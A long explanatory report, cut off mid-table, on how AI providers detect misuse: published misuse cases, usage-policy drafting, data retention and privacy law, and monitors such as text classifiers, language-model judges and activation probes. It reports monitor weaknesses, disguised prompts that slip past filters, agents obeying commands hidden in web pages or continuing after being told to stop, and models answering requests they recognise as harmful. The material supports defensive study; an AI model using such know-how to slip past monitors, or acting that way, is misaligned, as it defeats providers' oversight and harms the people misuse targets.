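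Users in China whom Anthropic links to state bodies had Claude compile files on Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhists and Falun Gong members, including anything officials could use as leverage against them. In another case, Claude at first refused to work on a report about suppressing unrest but later produced guidance that named ten private citizens for "control".

Other users did not get as far as building software. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that someone probably connected to a Chinese government entity asked ChatGPT for help with a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records and warn of travel by "high-risk" people connected with Uyghurs. The user did not ask ChatGPT to build any of it. A rule that covers only watching people would miss both this user and the consultant in Bamako.

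### Cyberattacks and weapons

The same report uses the term "gray zone" for requests that might be innocent or abusive depending on context, such as translating a text, changing some code or setting up a website. When ChatGPT refused to write malware for Russian-speaking criminals, they got it to write pieces of code with ordinary uses, which they probably assembled elsewhere. OpenAI banned them and found no evidence that its models had given them abilities they couldn't have got from public sources.

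Anthropic's cases from 2026 look worse than OpenAI's 2025 findings. In most of its cyber operations, AI carried out or coordinated parts of the attack itself. One group, whose methods fit Russian state espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them Ukrainian, and tampered with hotel internet services to reach particular guests. Microsoft had described the hotel technique in a report that July, under the name CaptiveCrunch, so two companies saw it. The difference between the 2025 and 2026 cases probably reflects more capable models, but different companies chose the cases, so it isn't a clean measure of change.

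The weapons cases include a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many, but not all, of the requests. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic banned the accounts and passed information to governments and companies.

Misuse is harder to identify in biology, because the same experiment can serve a vaccine or a weapon. Anthropic describes five cases, including a researcher planning work on how bird flu adapts to mammals, and says explicitly that it is not claiming any of the scientists intended harm. In two cases involving toxins, it banned the accounts for using Claude from countries where it offers no service, which is far easier to establish than an intention to build a weapon. The violation a provider acts on is therefore sometimes different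 from the misuse it is worried about.

### Abuse of the service itself

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It is a normal technique when the stronger model's owner agrees. Anthropic attributes to Alibaba an unauthorised distillation campaign that used thousands of fraudulent accounts for over 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026. Each exchange might look like an ordinary programming question, so the sign of misuse is the number of accounts and the pattern they share.

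The provider is the main victim, but it also wrote the rule and investigated the breach, in this case by a competitor. Anthropic notes that OpenAI and Google have reported similar campaigns, which gives its account some support. Outsiders also suffer some harm. Anthropic says that Moonshot, another Chinese developer, forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days and presented the replies as the work of its own model, Kimi. One customer, probably linked to the Chinese military, was using what it thought was Kimi to analyse camera footage of a single person's movements. Anthropic's investigators therefore found apparent surveillance by a customer who had never knowingly used Claude or agreed to let Anthropic see its requests.

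### Why these cases don't show how common misuse is

Providers choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. They cover seven areas of harm, which do not include child sexual abuse material, non-consensual intimate images, stalking or violence planned by individuals. Their absence is no reason to think these harms are rare, because a threat intelligence team mostly investigates organised operations rather than individuals, such as a man looking for his former partner's address.

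Even a complete list of bans would give a misleading picture of misuse, because it overrepresents the kinds that the provider is better at catching. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that 67.3% of the 832 accounts Anthropic studied after banning them for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026 had used AI for offensive tools such as malware. The share among all accounts engaged in cyber misuse could be different. Suppose 1,000 accounts write malware and another 1,000 write phishing emails, and the provider catches and bans 60% of the malware writers and 20% of the phishers. Malware writers then account for 600 of the 800 bans, or 75%, although they are half of the accounts misusing the system.

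The sources of leads also affect which operations are found. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public information. An operation that someone is already tracking therefore has more chances of being found than one nobody has heard of. Users in China, Russia and Iran may also be over-represented, since Anthropic and OpenAI do not offer their services there and anyone there who hides their location to use them has already broken a rule.

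OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it for scams. That may well be right, but the ratio is uncertain because scammers' actual use includes scams that OpenAI has missed.

Estimates of damage are weaker still, because they often come from the criminals. For the Cambodian operations, OpenAI relied on what scammers typed about their victims and the money they took, which it said it could not verify. Scammers reporting to a supervisor have reasons to exaggerate. OpenAI also had to reconsider the Category 3 rating it gave a Russian campaign in 2024, after outside researchers found that the campaign's partnerships with British websites were probably fictional.

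The reports are good evidence that certain misuses happen, and they give a minimum number of cases. They also show investigators what to look for. But a provider can't work out the base rate from them. The base rate is the share of all conversations that involve misuse, and a provider needs it to judge whether a monitor is worth running.

### Lawful uses that people dispute

Governments may lawfully do things that would be crimes for anyone else, such as tapping a phone. Mali's platform is a fairly easy case because its designer worked around a legal requirement. It is harder to say what a provider should do when an agency obeys the law but the provider still objects.

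In early 2026, the US defence department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic would not agree to mass surveillance of Americans. The department had a respectable case, because voters, legislatures and courts can hold a government to account, and none of them elected or appointed Anthropic. A supplier may also know very little about the operation it objects to. In Anthropic's favour, lawmakers wrote many surveillance laws when combining millions of people's records took more analysts than any agency had. An agency might now acquire each record lawfully and still combine them into a kind of surveillance that the legislature never considered. A company is also generally free to decline a contract.

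"Any lawful purpose" is also a problem as a worldwide standard because much of what Chinese police did with Claude was presumably lawful in China. A provider that bans those users but accepts every lawful use by an American agency is judging governments, even if its policy doesn't say so. OpenAI does this openly, saying it wants to keep authoritarian regimes from using AI to control their citizens. But many democracies also check airline bookings against police watch lists, which is similar in outline to the proposal about Uyghur travellers. The important differences are whether the list consists of suspects or an ethnic group, and whether someone on it can go to an independent court. A provider could write conditions on both points into its usage policy and apply them to every government. Some governments would refuse to sign, and the provider would lose their business.

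### A rule that protects the model

Since 12 November 2026, Anthropic has banned "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models. The ban is unusual in that no third party suffers. Kimmins (2026) reports in *AI Giant Bans Users Who Bully Its Chatbot* that it applies only in extreme cases where a user is repeatedly cruel for no discernible purpose. Ordinary frustration, dark fiction and research are exempt. Anthropic says it is "highly uncertain" whether Claude has any moral status.

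The usual arguments for monitoring don't support this rule, because they rest on harm to third parties. If Claude can suffer, perhaps the rules should protect it too, but if it can't, the user is just being unpleasant to software in private. The proportionality test gives no clear answer, because nobody knows whether there is any harm or how large it is.

That uncertainty can perhaps justify a precaution that takes little effort. The main means of enforcement takes little, because since August 2025 Claude has been able to end an abusive conversation without an employee reading it. A team of reviewers searching private conversations for cruelty would be much harder to justify. Kimmins notes that it is unclear how Anthropic will tell frustration from gratuitous cruelty, and reviewers would presumably struggle with this too.

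### Turning "surveillance" into a testable rule

If a provider starts with the rule "Do not use this service for surveillance," two reviewers could read the same conversation and disagree about whether the user broke it. A hospital checking who opened a patient's file is doing surveillance of a sort. The user who wanted a proposal about Uyghur travel could reply that he only asked for a document.

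Anthropic's policy is more specific, and prohibits "non-consensual surveillance and profiling". But some scrutiny, such as a journalist's of a minister, needs no consent. The rule also needs to name the acts it covers, include the building of tools, and list its exceptions. A second draft might read:

> This service must not be used to identify, locate, track or profile particular people without their consent, or to design, build or promote a tool for doing so. The exceptions are (a) examining what public officials do in office; (b) security checks that an organisation makes on its own systems or premises, after telling the people affected; and (c) investigating named suspects under a court order that the customer has shown to the provider. Exceptions (b) and (c) never cover selecting people for their religion, ethnicity, political views or peaceful protest.

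The provider can then try the draft on cases.

| Case | Result | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| A journalist lists a minister's official trips from published records | Permitted | It concerns conduct in office |
| A hospital that has warned its staff checks who opened a patient's file | Permitted | It is the hospital's own system, and the staff know |
| A shop counts its visitors without recognising anyone | Permitted | It singles out no particular person |
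| A customer puts names to the faces at a demonstration | Prohibited | The marchers have not agreed, and no exception applies |
| A consultant designs software that compiles a file on any phone number without a court order | Prohibited | The rule covers building tools |
| A man asks for his former partner's new address | Prohibited | He wants to locate someone who has not agreed |
| A woman asks for a man's court record before a first date | Unclear | Does she want to know if he is violent, or everything about him? |
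| A human rights group tries to identify soldiers in a video of a killing | Unclear | Who will receive the names, and what will they do with them? |
| A user asks how to store millions of downloaded social media posts | Unclear | Whose posts are they, and what will happen to the authors? |

Read literally, the draft prohibits the woman's request, which seems wrong. The provider could add an exception for people checking on their own safety, but a stalker would claim it too. A better exception would depend on the information requested, covering public records of violence but never a home address or someone's movements. The woman would get most of what she needs without the provider giving an address to a stalker who tells the same story. A conversation will rarely contain enough information to decide the human rights group's case, so the provider may have to ask who the group is and approve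 its work in advance.

In June 2026, OpenAI reported a case similar to the storage question. A user wanted a concept for a system that would collect "harmful" posts by "key persons", store them and send out risk notifications. ChatGPT gave about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data but did not explain how to collect it. The draft prohibits the request because the user had explained whom the system would track. The same advice would be fine for a user who had asked only about storage. A reviewer therefore needs to see the request as well as the answer, and sometimes the earlier messages.

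Before using the rule, the provider can have two reviewers separately apply it to the same 100 old conversations. Where they disagree, the wording probably needs work. The sample should consist mostly of hard cases. If 95 of the conversations are about recipes and homework, the reviewers will agree on at least 95% of the sample even if they disagree on all five of the others.

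## Choosing what to record and who may read it

A reviewer can apply a usage policy only to conversations the provider has kept, and nearly all of these will come from people who did nothing wrong. Before the provider knows which records will matter, it has to decide what to record, how long to keep it and who may open it.

### The design choices

The Cambridge group that proposed monitoring customers' use of AI services in 2020 followed up with *Monitoring AI Services for Misuse* (Javadi, Norval and colleagues, 2021). The paper divides the design of a misuse indicator, a pattern of use that deserves a closer look, into choices about source information, analysis and record keeping. Those choices might work out as follows for the face recognition service.

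| Choice | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Record only metadata**, such as times, sizes and account names | The provider has most of it already, for billing | A wedding photographer and someone screening protesters may look the same |
| **Record content**, meaning the images and the results | The provider can see that the images show a protest | It now holds pictures of everyone who was there |
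| **Look for known traits**, such as placards together with many faces | The provider can check each request and then discard it | It misses any misuse that nobody has thought of |
| **Look for unusual behaviour** | It may discover a new kind of misuse | It needs records of ordinary customers for comparison, and unusual customers are often innocent |
| **Analyse one customer at a time** | Customers' records stay separate | It misses operations that use several accounts |
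| **Compare many customers** | Linked accounts and outliers show up | The provider combines records that customers expect it to keep apart |
| **Keep records temporarily** | There is less to steal, browse or hand over to a court | Evidence of slow misuse disappears |
| **Keep records permanently** | The provider can recheck old cases when it learns of a new kind of misuse | Every harmless customer stays on file |

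How much a provider needs to store depends on how it looks for misuse. It needs very little storage to look for known traits in one customer's requests, but a great deal to compare all its customers to try to discover new misuse.

Some records fall between metadata and content. To compare faces, a service turns each one into an encoding, a list of numbers that is similar for different pictures of the same person. Without storing photographs, the provider can group similar encodings and count the groups to estimate how many different people a customer has looked at. Javadi and colleagues found this a promising way to spot surveillance.

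The count alone would also flag the marathon photographer. To find out whether a customer is building a database of faces, the provider could instead check whether the same face recurs in unrelated settings. But it would have to keep the encodings, which are enough to recognise the person again, so it would be building such a database itself.

Counting also takes computing time. *Usage Pattern Monitoring for the misuse of 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'* (Javadi, 2020) reports timings for three methods on lists of up to 1,000 different faces, and the slowest runs appear to have taken tens of minutes. A single protest can easily supply more faces than that. The same slides list a lack of real-world data as a challenge, and without it nobody can say how often the monitoring would catch a real misuser.

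The right storage period depends on how slowly the misuse unfolds. Suppose a customer uploads pictures of a demonstration every Saturday. If the provider stores nothing, it sees only the current demonstration. With 30 days of storage it can compare four or five demonstrations, and with 90 days, twelve or thirteen. But a thief who broke into the 90-day store would get three times as many pictures of innocent people. Longer storage also adds almost nothing when the misuse is a single request for help with a weapon, so any single period for all kinds of misuse is a compromise.

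### Who can see what

A provider that records everything it can still sees only part of what happens. The Ada Lovelace Institute has mapped who in the AI supply chain holds the information that regulators and civil society need for monitoring. For misuse, that information is divided roughly as follows.

| Who | What they can see | What they usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| A provider with its own chatbot | The conversation and the account | What the user does with the answer |
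| A provider whose model runs inside a deployer's product | The deployer's requests | Who typed them, and what the deployer told that person |
| A deployer | Its own users and what they do in its product | The provider's other customers |
| Someone running a downloaded model | Everything | (Nobody else sees anything) |

A provider may learn very little from a deployer's requests, as with the dating apps that ran on Claude. A deployer can help by attaching a coded user identifier to each request. The provider then knows whether forty worrying requests came from one person or forty, without learning anyone's name. If the provider can't tell users apart, the only account it can close is the deployer's, which also cuts off everyone using the product properly.

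Some customers use a model through a cloud company. Google Cloud says that customers who use Claude Fable 5 through Google must let Google share the stored prompts and responses with Anthropic for abuse monitoring. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* adds that the data stays in Google's cloud, so Anthropic presumably monitors it there.

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, may have no provider. A person who runs one on her own computer has the only record of what she did, so the developer would have to learn of any misuse from the police or the newspapers. If a company runs the downloaded model for other people, it becomes the provider and can monitor them. Mali's interception platform now uses a different model on the intelligence agency's own machines, where Anthropic cannot monitor it. A developer who believes that a model is safe only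 with monitoring has a strong reason not to release its weights.

### When an agent uses tools

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser, an email account or a program that runs code. Suppose a user tells an agent to find out who attended a march. The agent downloads public photographs, sends the faces to a matching service, looks up addresses and fills in a spreadsheet. Because the user typed only one sentence, most of the evidence is in the tool calls, which are the instructions the agent sent to its tools.

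Logs of an agent's actions are in one respect better evidence than chat logs. A chatbot's provider has to guess whether the user acted on an answer, but an agent's provider can see, for example, that its model looked up 300 addresses. Agent logs are also more invasive, because an agent that tidies somebody's inbox will give the provider copies of emails from hundreds of people who have never heard of the company.

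It also becomes harder to know who is responsible for an action. The user may have asked for it, the agent may have obeyed a command hidden in a web page, or a thief may be using the customer's password. The agent may also have exceeded its instructions. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives the example of an agent that continues after the user has told it to stop. A useful log therefore records where each instruction came from beside the action that followed, because without that information the provider might ban the victim.

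The provider controls only part of the record. OpenAI warns in its current rules that data sent to an outside tool server falls under that server's own retention policy. OpenAI may know what its model sent to an address lookup service and what came back, but not what other information the service holds about the same customer.

There is still little guidance on these choices. RAND's *Recording Agent and Model Activity, Tool Invocation, and Prompt Chains* recommends analysing these records for dual-use patterns, meaning activity that could serve a good or a harmful purpose. But it mostly refers the reader to commercial products, and it borrows a definition of agent monitoring that is largely about output quality: whether the agent works "reliably, fairly, and efficiently".

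### What the companies keep

The big providers store prompts and answers by default. The table covers organisations and developers who build on the models, usually through an API, which lets one program call another.

| Company | Usual storage for abuse monitoring | Who at the company may read it | Who can avoid storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Up to 30 days | Staff, with limits that depend on the customer's arrangement | Customers whom OpenAI approves |
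| Anthropic | 30 days | A small group of approved reviewers, for example after a flag | Customers with a special agreement, with restrictions for the strongest models |
| Google | 55 days for the Gemini API, up to 90 for Google Cloud | Authorised employees, after a flag | Google Cloud customers with a master agreement, and others on request |
| Microsoft (Azure OpenAI) | Up to 30 days | Authorised employees, after a flag | Customers whom Microsoft approves |

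The 55-day period comes from Google's page for developers who use the Gemini API. The 90-day limit for Google Cloud, the route for large organisations, comes from IntuitionLabs, a software company in the life sciences. Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring* says that employees who assess a flagged prompt may ask the customer for clarification, and that customers with a master agreement are exempt by default.

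Providers often keep flagged content much longer. Anthropic keeps a flagged conversation for up to two years and the monitor's score for up to seven, according to its *How long do you store my organization's data?*. An automated flag is enough to trigger this, so if a monitor wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless conversations, 1,000 out of every million may stay on file for two years. OpenAI sets no fixed limit and may keep logs beyond 30 days if the law requires it or if it is reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people.

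Anthropic describes the strictest controls on who can read stored conversations, at least for its strongest models. By default, no employee can read them, and a log that reviewers cannot alter records any access they are given. These controls protect users from casual browsing by employees better than a written rule would, although someone has to check the log.

Individuals get less choice than organisations. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* explains that Anthropic keeps a consumer's chats until she deletes them, then removes them from its systems within 30 days. If she has allowed training on her chats, Anthropic may keep them for up to five years in a form that does not identify her. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* points out that ordinary ChatGPT plans never had zero data retention, under which a provider keeps no prompts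 or answers after processing them.

The customers who can avoid having their data stored are mostly large organisations with lawyers and a sales contact, while a teenager asking about homework has theirs kept for 30 days or more. This arrangement has some justification, because the provider knows who the exempt customers are, many of them have legal duties of confidentiality, and OpenAI makes them responsible for their own users' conduct. But size is a poor guide to good behaviour, as Microsoft found with the Israeli defence ministry.

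OpenAI and Anthropic run automated checks on each request even when a customer has zero retention, but without stored records they can't examine several requests together. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic began to require 30 days of storage for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, then its strongest models, even for customers who otherwise had zero retention. It explained that some attackers try hundreds of versions of the same request, and that espionage and extortion campaigns only become visible across many requests. These are good reasons to keep records for a while, but they don't show that 30 days is the right period.

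Customers in regulated industries objected to the retention requirement, and in September Anthropic offered some of them an exemption. The CX Today headline, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, slightly overstates the change. In November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* still listed 30 days as the default for the strongest models. Eligible customers could have zero retention for their own internal applications for a limited time, until a new system was ready.

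### Legal permission to look

In the United States, the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 restricts companies' access to their users' communications. de Mello Barreto (2025), in *Balancing Safety and Privacy*, lists four exceptions that matter for AI providers:

- **Consent.** Companies usually try to obtain it through their privacy policies, though lawyers often question whether this is sufficient.
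- **Ordinary course of business.** A company may access communications where it needs to in order to run its service.
- **Rights and property.** A provider may protect itself, for instance against a competitor copying its model.
- **Emergencies.** A provider may disclose communications to the authorities if it reasonably believes that someone is in immediate danger of death or serious injury.

These exceptions probably cover most automated scanning of a provider's own service. The third fits fraudulent accounts that copy a model, which harm the provider directly, better than it fits stalking, which harms someone else. The emergency exception lets a provider pass on what it already knows but does not itself permit searching. Congress wrote the Act with telephone and email companies in mind, and a chatbot provider can argue that nobody is intercepting anything because users are writing to the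 provider's own system.

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a lawful basis for any use of personal data, which includes names, prompts and many IP addresses. Javadi and colleagues argued in 2020 that a provider that monitors its customers is probably the "controller" of the data it uses, meaning the party that decides why and how to use the data and is responsible for that use. A provider that normally follows a deployer's instructions would take on this responsibility when it starts looking for misuse.

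Consent is an awkward basis for monitoring because people can withdraw it at any time, and scammers would do so to avoid detection. Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* instead cites the company's legitimate interests, which include preventing fraud and abuse. A company that uses this basis must have a genuine purpose, use only the data that purpose requires, and weigh its interests against those of the people concerned, much as in the proportionality test. The GDPR also limits how long a company may keep personal data, so Anthropic must justify keeping a score for seven years as well as creating it.

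Recording sensitive data is harder to justify. Under the GDPR, a legitimate interest is not enough to process information about health, religion, political opinions and a few other subjects. Javadi and colleagues thought that a provider would probably need explicit consent from everyone concerned. The provider would need that consent before processing the data, but it can't tell whose consent it needs without processing it. A user who writes about her sister's illness could consent for herself, but the provider has no way to ask the sister.

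A strict reading of this would rule out scanning almost any general-purpose chatbot in Europe, since users often mention their health. Providers evidently read the law less strictly. Javadi and colleagues saw one solution, which is for the EU or a member state to pass a law that requires monitoring in the public interest and includes safeguards. Monitoring required by such a law would be easier to justify legally than voluntary monitoring.

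### Services that the provider cannot read

Ordinary zero retention is a provider's promise not to store customers' content. The provider's computers still handle that content as readable text, and the promise has exceptions. If OpenAI's scanner detects possible child sexual abuse material in an uploaded image, OpenAI keeps the image for manual review whatever the customer's settings. OpenAI can also notify a customer in writing that certain models no longer qualify for zero retention, if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent a severe risk. Staff can then read what the monitors flag.

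Two systems from 2026 are meant to prevent the provider from accessing the records while still searching them for misuse. OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing in August, and Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* followed in September. In both, the customer can keep the stored conversations on infrastructure it controls, and automated systems look for patterns across them without anyone at the provider needing to read them.

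The OpenAI and Anthropic systems seem to differ in who receives the flag. With OpenAI's system, the customer gets the full alert, and OpenAI gets only the category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act. Anthropic describes flags that go directly to the customer, whose own staff "take it from there". This works well if a thief has stolen a bank's password or an employee is misusing the bank's account, because the bank is then a victim and wants to know. It would work badly if the customer itself were tracking protesters, because the alert would go to the organization responsible. Anthropic's examples of what its system looks for are attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and signs of stolen credentials. A large bank is an unlikely culprit in any of these, but a security ministry may be a likelier one.

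Confidential computing offers stronger protection by running the model in a part of the machine's memory that the machine's operator cannot read. Before sending a message, the user's device requests a signed statement from the hardware identifying the software that is running, and sends the message only if it recognises that software. This check is called remote attestation. If the hardware is sound and someone competent has inspected the software, confidential computing and remote attestation can replace the operator's promise not to read messages with something closer to an inability to read them.

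If a provider builds a service in this way and lets no readable text out, its staff cannot read a flagged conversation. They cannot search last month's conversations for a scam they heard about this morning, or check whether a flag was a mistake. But quite a lot can still run:

- a monitor inside the protected hardware, which reads each request and can block it
- a counter, also inside, which notices that an account has triggered the monitor ten times
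- a limited signal to the provider, giving only the type of misuse and how serious it is
- ordinary checks on metadata outside, such as the number, time and size of requests

Attestation also protects users against a monitor whose scope expands. If the provider extended a scan for weapons to cover political speech, the software would change and so would the signed statement. But every legitimate improvement to the monitor also changes the statement, and users then have to decide whether to trust the new version. In the 2026 conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the head of OpenAI's team for private infrastructure, lists software updates among the unsolved challenges, along with incidents and appeals.

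Appeals are difficult because the provider can't see the evidence. Under OpenAI's system, a hospital that loses access over its research on toxins can share the relevant conversations to show that its use was legitimate. But a law firm may have a duty to keep its clients' papers secret, so the provider can't infer guilt from its refusal to share them.

A provider sees even less when a model runs entirely on the user's own phone or laptop. The device can run a monitor that declines a request or warns the user, but only if the owner leaves it in place. The provider learns nothing unless the device sends a report, and then the service is no longer entirely private. De Mello Barreto also mentions homomorphic encryption, a technique for computing on data without decrypting it, which some companies are trying to apply to AI models. A provider could in principle run a monitor on the encrypted text,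 but the result would also be encrypted, and normally only the user would have the key.

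## Detecting misuse within a conversation

Providers could not pay people to read every conversation they store, so they rely on monitors, which are automated tools that examine use of the system and flag possible misuse. Three types are common: a classifier trained on text, a second language model that reads the exchange, and a probe that examines the model's internal activations as it runs.

Suppose a man asks a chatbot to find out where his former partner lives. He provides her name, her last employer and the town where her sister lives, and the chatbot gives him the correct address. Each type of monitor uses a different method to distinguish his request from one made by someone looking for an old school friend.

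### A classifier trained on text

A text classifier takes in a passage and returns a score for how likely it is to involve misuse. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, describes one way to make one:

1. The provider writes rules about what is allowed and what is not.
2. A language model uses the rules to write a large number of example conversations of both kinds.
3. The provider trains another model on the examples, along with a large stock of harmless text, until it can tell the two kinds apart.
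4. The trained classifier scores live conversations, and the provider blocks or flags those that score above a threshold.

To detect a user trying to locate a former partner, the provider would write a rule about locating people and train a classifier on generated requests from jealous exes, worried parents, debt collectors and school friends. The classifier learns whatever distinguishes the prohibited examples from the rest, so if all the exes sound angry, it may learn to detect anger rather than prohibited requests.

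The first version of Anthropic's classifier system used one classifier for what the user wrote and another for what the model wrote. But an answer can look harmless without the question. "She usually leaves at half past eight" could be about a babysitter or about someone the user is stalking. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested a single classifier that reads each part of the answer together with the question. Paid testers who tried to get past it found serious weaknesses less than half as often per attempt as with the first version, but this is based on only two weaknesses in the new version and 13 in the old. The new version also needed about 50% more computing.

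### A second language model

A provider can also have a general-purpose language model judge the conversation without training it for the task. A program puts the conversation and the policy into a prompt that asks for a verdict, then reads the reply. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) used a prompt that contained 42 detailed policy questions and asked for a score from 0 to 100.

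The provider can change the rules by editing the monitor's prompt, so a rule against locating former partners could take effect the same day. The monitor can also explain its flags, which helps reviewers. The main disadvantage is cost. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) says that checking every interaction with a model as capable as the one it monitors could double the cost of the service.

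A second model can catch some of the harmful requests that a chatbot answers, even if it is a copy of the same model, because models often answer requests that they would classify as harmful if asked. Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this for up to 30% of prompts and Mistral Large for more than half. Presumably a bad request is easier to recognise when the model is not also being asked to answer it.

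### A probe

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, on the way to choosing the next token. A probe is a small classifier that reads the activations instead of the text. The simplest kind is a linear probe:

1. The provider runs labelled conversations, some harmful and some harmless, through the model and records the activations.
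2. A training program finds a weight for each activation, so that harmful conversations get high totals and harmless ones get low totals.
3. In live use, the probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1.

In symbols, the score is p = σ(w·h + b), where h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). For example, if the activations are 2, −1 and 3, the weights are 0.5, 1 and 1, and the constant is −1, then w·h + b is 2 and the score is about 0.88. Real probes use far more activations; the one that Alfano and colleagues built at the AI company Reflection AI uses 5,120 for every token.

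A single odd token can produce a high score by accident. Cunningham and colleagues dealt with this by averaging the probe's scores over 16 tokens during training, so that a high score requires several suspicious tokens in a row. Reflection AI's probe has a small memory that it updates at each token, so its score also depends on what came earlier in the conversation.

Probes take little computation because they use activations the model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion to run even a small separate language model. A probe can also distinguish "find my ex" from "find my old classmate" before the model has written a word, if their activations differ.

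It is less clear how hard probes are to fool. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* says that a model's internal representations are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than its final output. But Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind report that their techniques do little against attackers who adapt. They also found that probes can do much worse on inputs unlike their training examples, such as very long ones. They redesigned the probe to handle long inputs, and Google now uses probes of this kind in Gemini.

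### Cost, delay and access

| | Text classifier | Second language model | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What it reads** | Messages, separately or together | Messages and the written policy, and an agent's tool calls if the provider includes them | The model's activations |
| **Extra computing** | 23.7% for Anthropic's first version | Up to the cost of the service itself | Very little |
| **Delay** | Short, if it scores the answer as the model writes it | Usually the longest | Usually the shortest |
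| **Changing the rules** | Train it again | Edit the prompt | Train it again, and also for each new model |
| **Who can run it** | Anyone with the text | Anyone with the text | Only someone with access to the model's internals |

A deployer that rents a model, such as a dating company, can run a text monitor on its users' conversations, but it can't run a probe because it never receives the model's activations. A probe also outputs only a score, so a reviewer who receives a 0.88 still has to read the conversation to find out what was wrong.

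How much delay users notice depends partly on where the provider puts the monitor. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes software that can run a probe inline or asynchronously. An inline probe scores the activations before the model produces its next token, so it can stop an answer mid-sentence. An asynchronous probe runs alongside the model and adds no delay, but the user may have read the text by the time the probe flags it. If an inline probe is too slow, the provider has to either let the answer through unchecked or block a user who has probably done nothing wrong.

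Probes use very little computing, but they can still slow a busy system. Reflection AI tested its probe on a system with 64 simultaneous users. When the probe shared a processor with the model, output fell by 4.8% and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe its own processor reduced the loss of output to 0.6%, but requires buying extra hardware.

Providers can also combine monitors in a cascade, in which a monitor that needs little computing checks everything and a more demanding one checks only what looks suspicious. In December 2025 Anthropic ran such a system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic. A probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to a trained classifier, and the two monitors' combined scores led to refusals for 0.05% of queries. Anthropic estimates that the system adds roughly 1% to computing. Kramár and colleagues used a probe to decide clear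 cases, whether harmful or harmless, and consulted a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on the uncertain ones. This combination made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error were wide.

### Do general models make better monitors?

Two figures describe how well a monitor performs. Recall is the share of misuse it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless use it flags. A provider can raise recall by lowering the threshold for a flag, but this also raises the false positive rate, up to the point where the monitor flags everything and both figures are 100%.

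Mariaccia and colleagues compared five commercial monitoring products with general models that they asked to answer 1 if a prompt was harmful and 0 if it was not. They used 330 harmless, 330 borderline and 330 harmful prompts, with the harmful ones spread evenly over 11 kinds of harm. They also used more than 5,000 versions that disguised the request.

| Monitor | Plain harmful prompts flagged | Disguised harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged |
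|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (general model) | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 (general model) | 76.4% | 60.5% | 0.7% |
| NeMo (product) | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% |
| Lakera Guard (product) | 66.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% |
| LLM Guard (product) | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% |

(The study's main results appear to have the headings for plain and disguised prompts the wrong way round. The table here follows the study's own breakdown by kind of harm.)

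LLM Guard had the strangest results, flagging most of the disguised requests and almost none of the plain ones. It was evidently responding to the disguise, partly because it is designed for that. Mariaccia and colleagues describe it as focused on attempts to get around a model's safeguards. It would still be a poor tool for a provider trying to find stalkers, because a stalker may make a request without disguising it.

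The "bitter lesson" of the title is an older idea in AI research, that general methods with plenty of computing power tend to beat specialised ones. The results support it, but less strongly than the title suggests. NeMo is itself a general model, GPT-3.5, with an elaborate prompt. It did about as well as GPT-4 on plain harmful prompts. The main difference was that it flagged over twelve times as many harmless ones. GPT-4 also had an advantage because Mariaccia and colleagues used it to draft the labels, although people checked the harmful and borderline ones.

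The study's overall score favours monitors that rarely flag anything. Half of it depends on not flagging harmless prompts, so a monitor that never flagged anything would score 0.5 out of 1, compared with 0.70 for LLM Guard. The experiments date from early 2025, tested single prompts rather than conversations, and could not include the monitors that Anthropic and other large providers run for themselves. The results are decent evidence that buying a cheap filter is not enough, but little evidence of how well a specialised monitor with a large budget would work.

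### A specialised probe against a general model

Reflection AI's probe is a monitor of that kind. Alfano and colleagues trained it to detect one kind of misuse, cyberattacks, using more than a million labelled chunks of agent sessions. The sessions came from real deployments, outside suppliers and an automated attacker that tried to get the company's model, Beam, to misbehave. The researchers call each session a trace and divide it into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation. A language model labelled each chunk as harmful or harmless by working through a series of policy questions.

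They then compared the probe with three general models, including Moonshot's Kimi K3, on 6,282 traces kept out of training. To make the comparison fair, they set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of the harmless traces in a separate set.

| | Probe | Kimi K3 |
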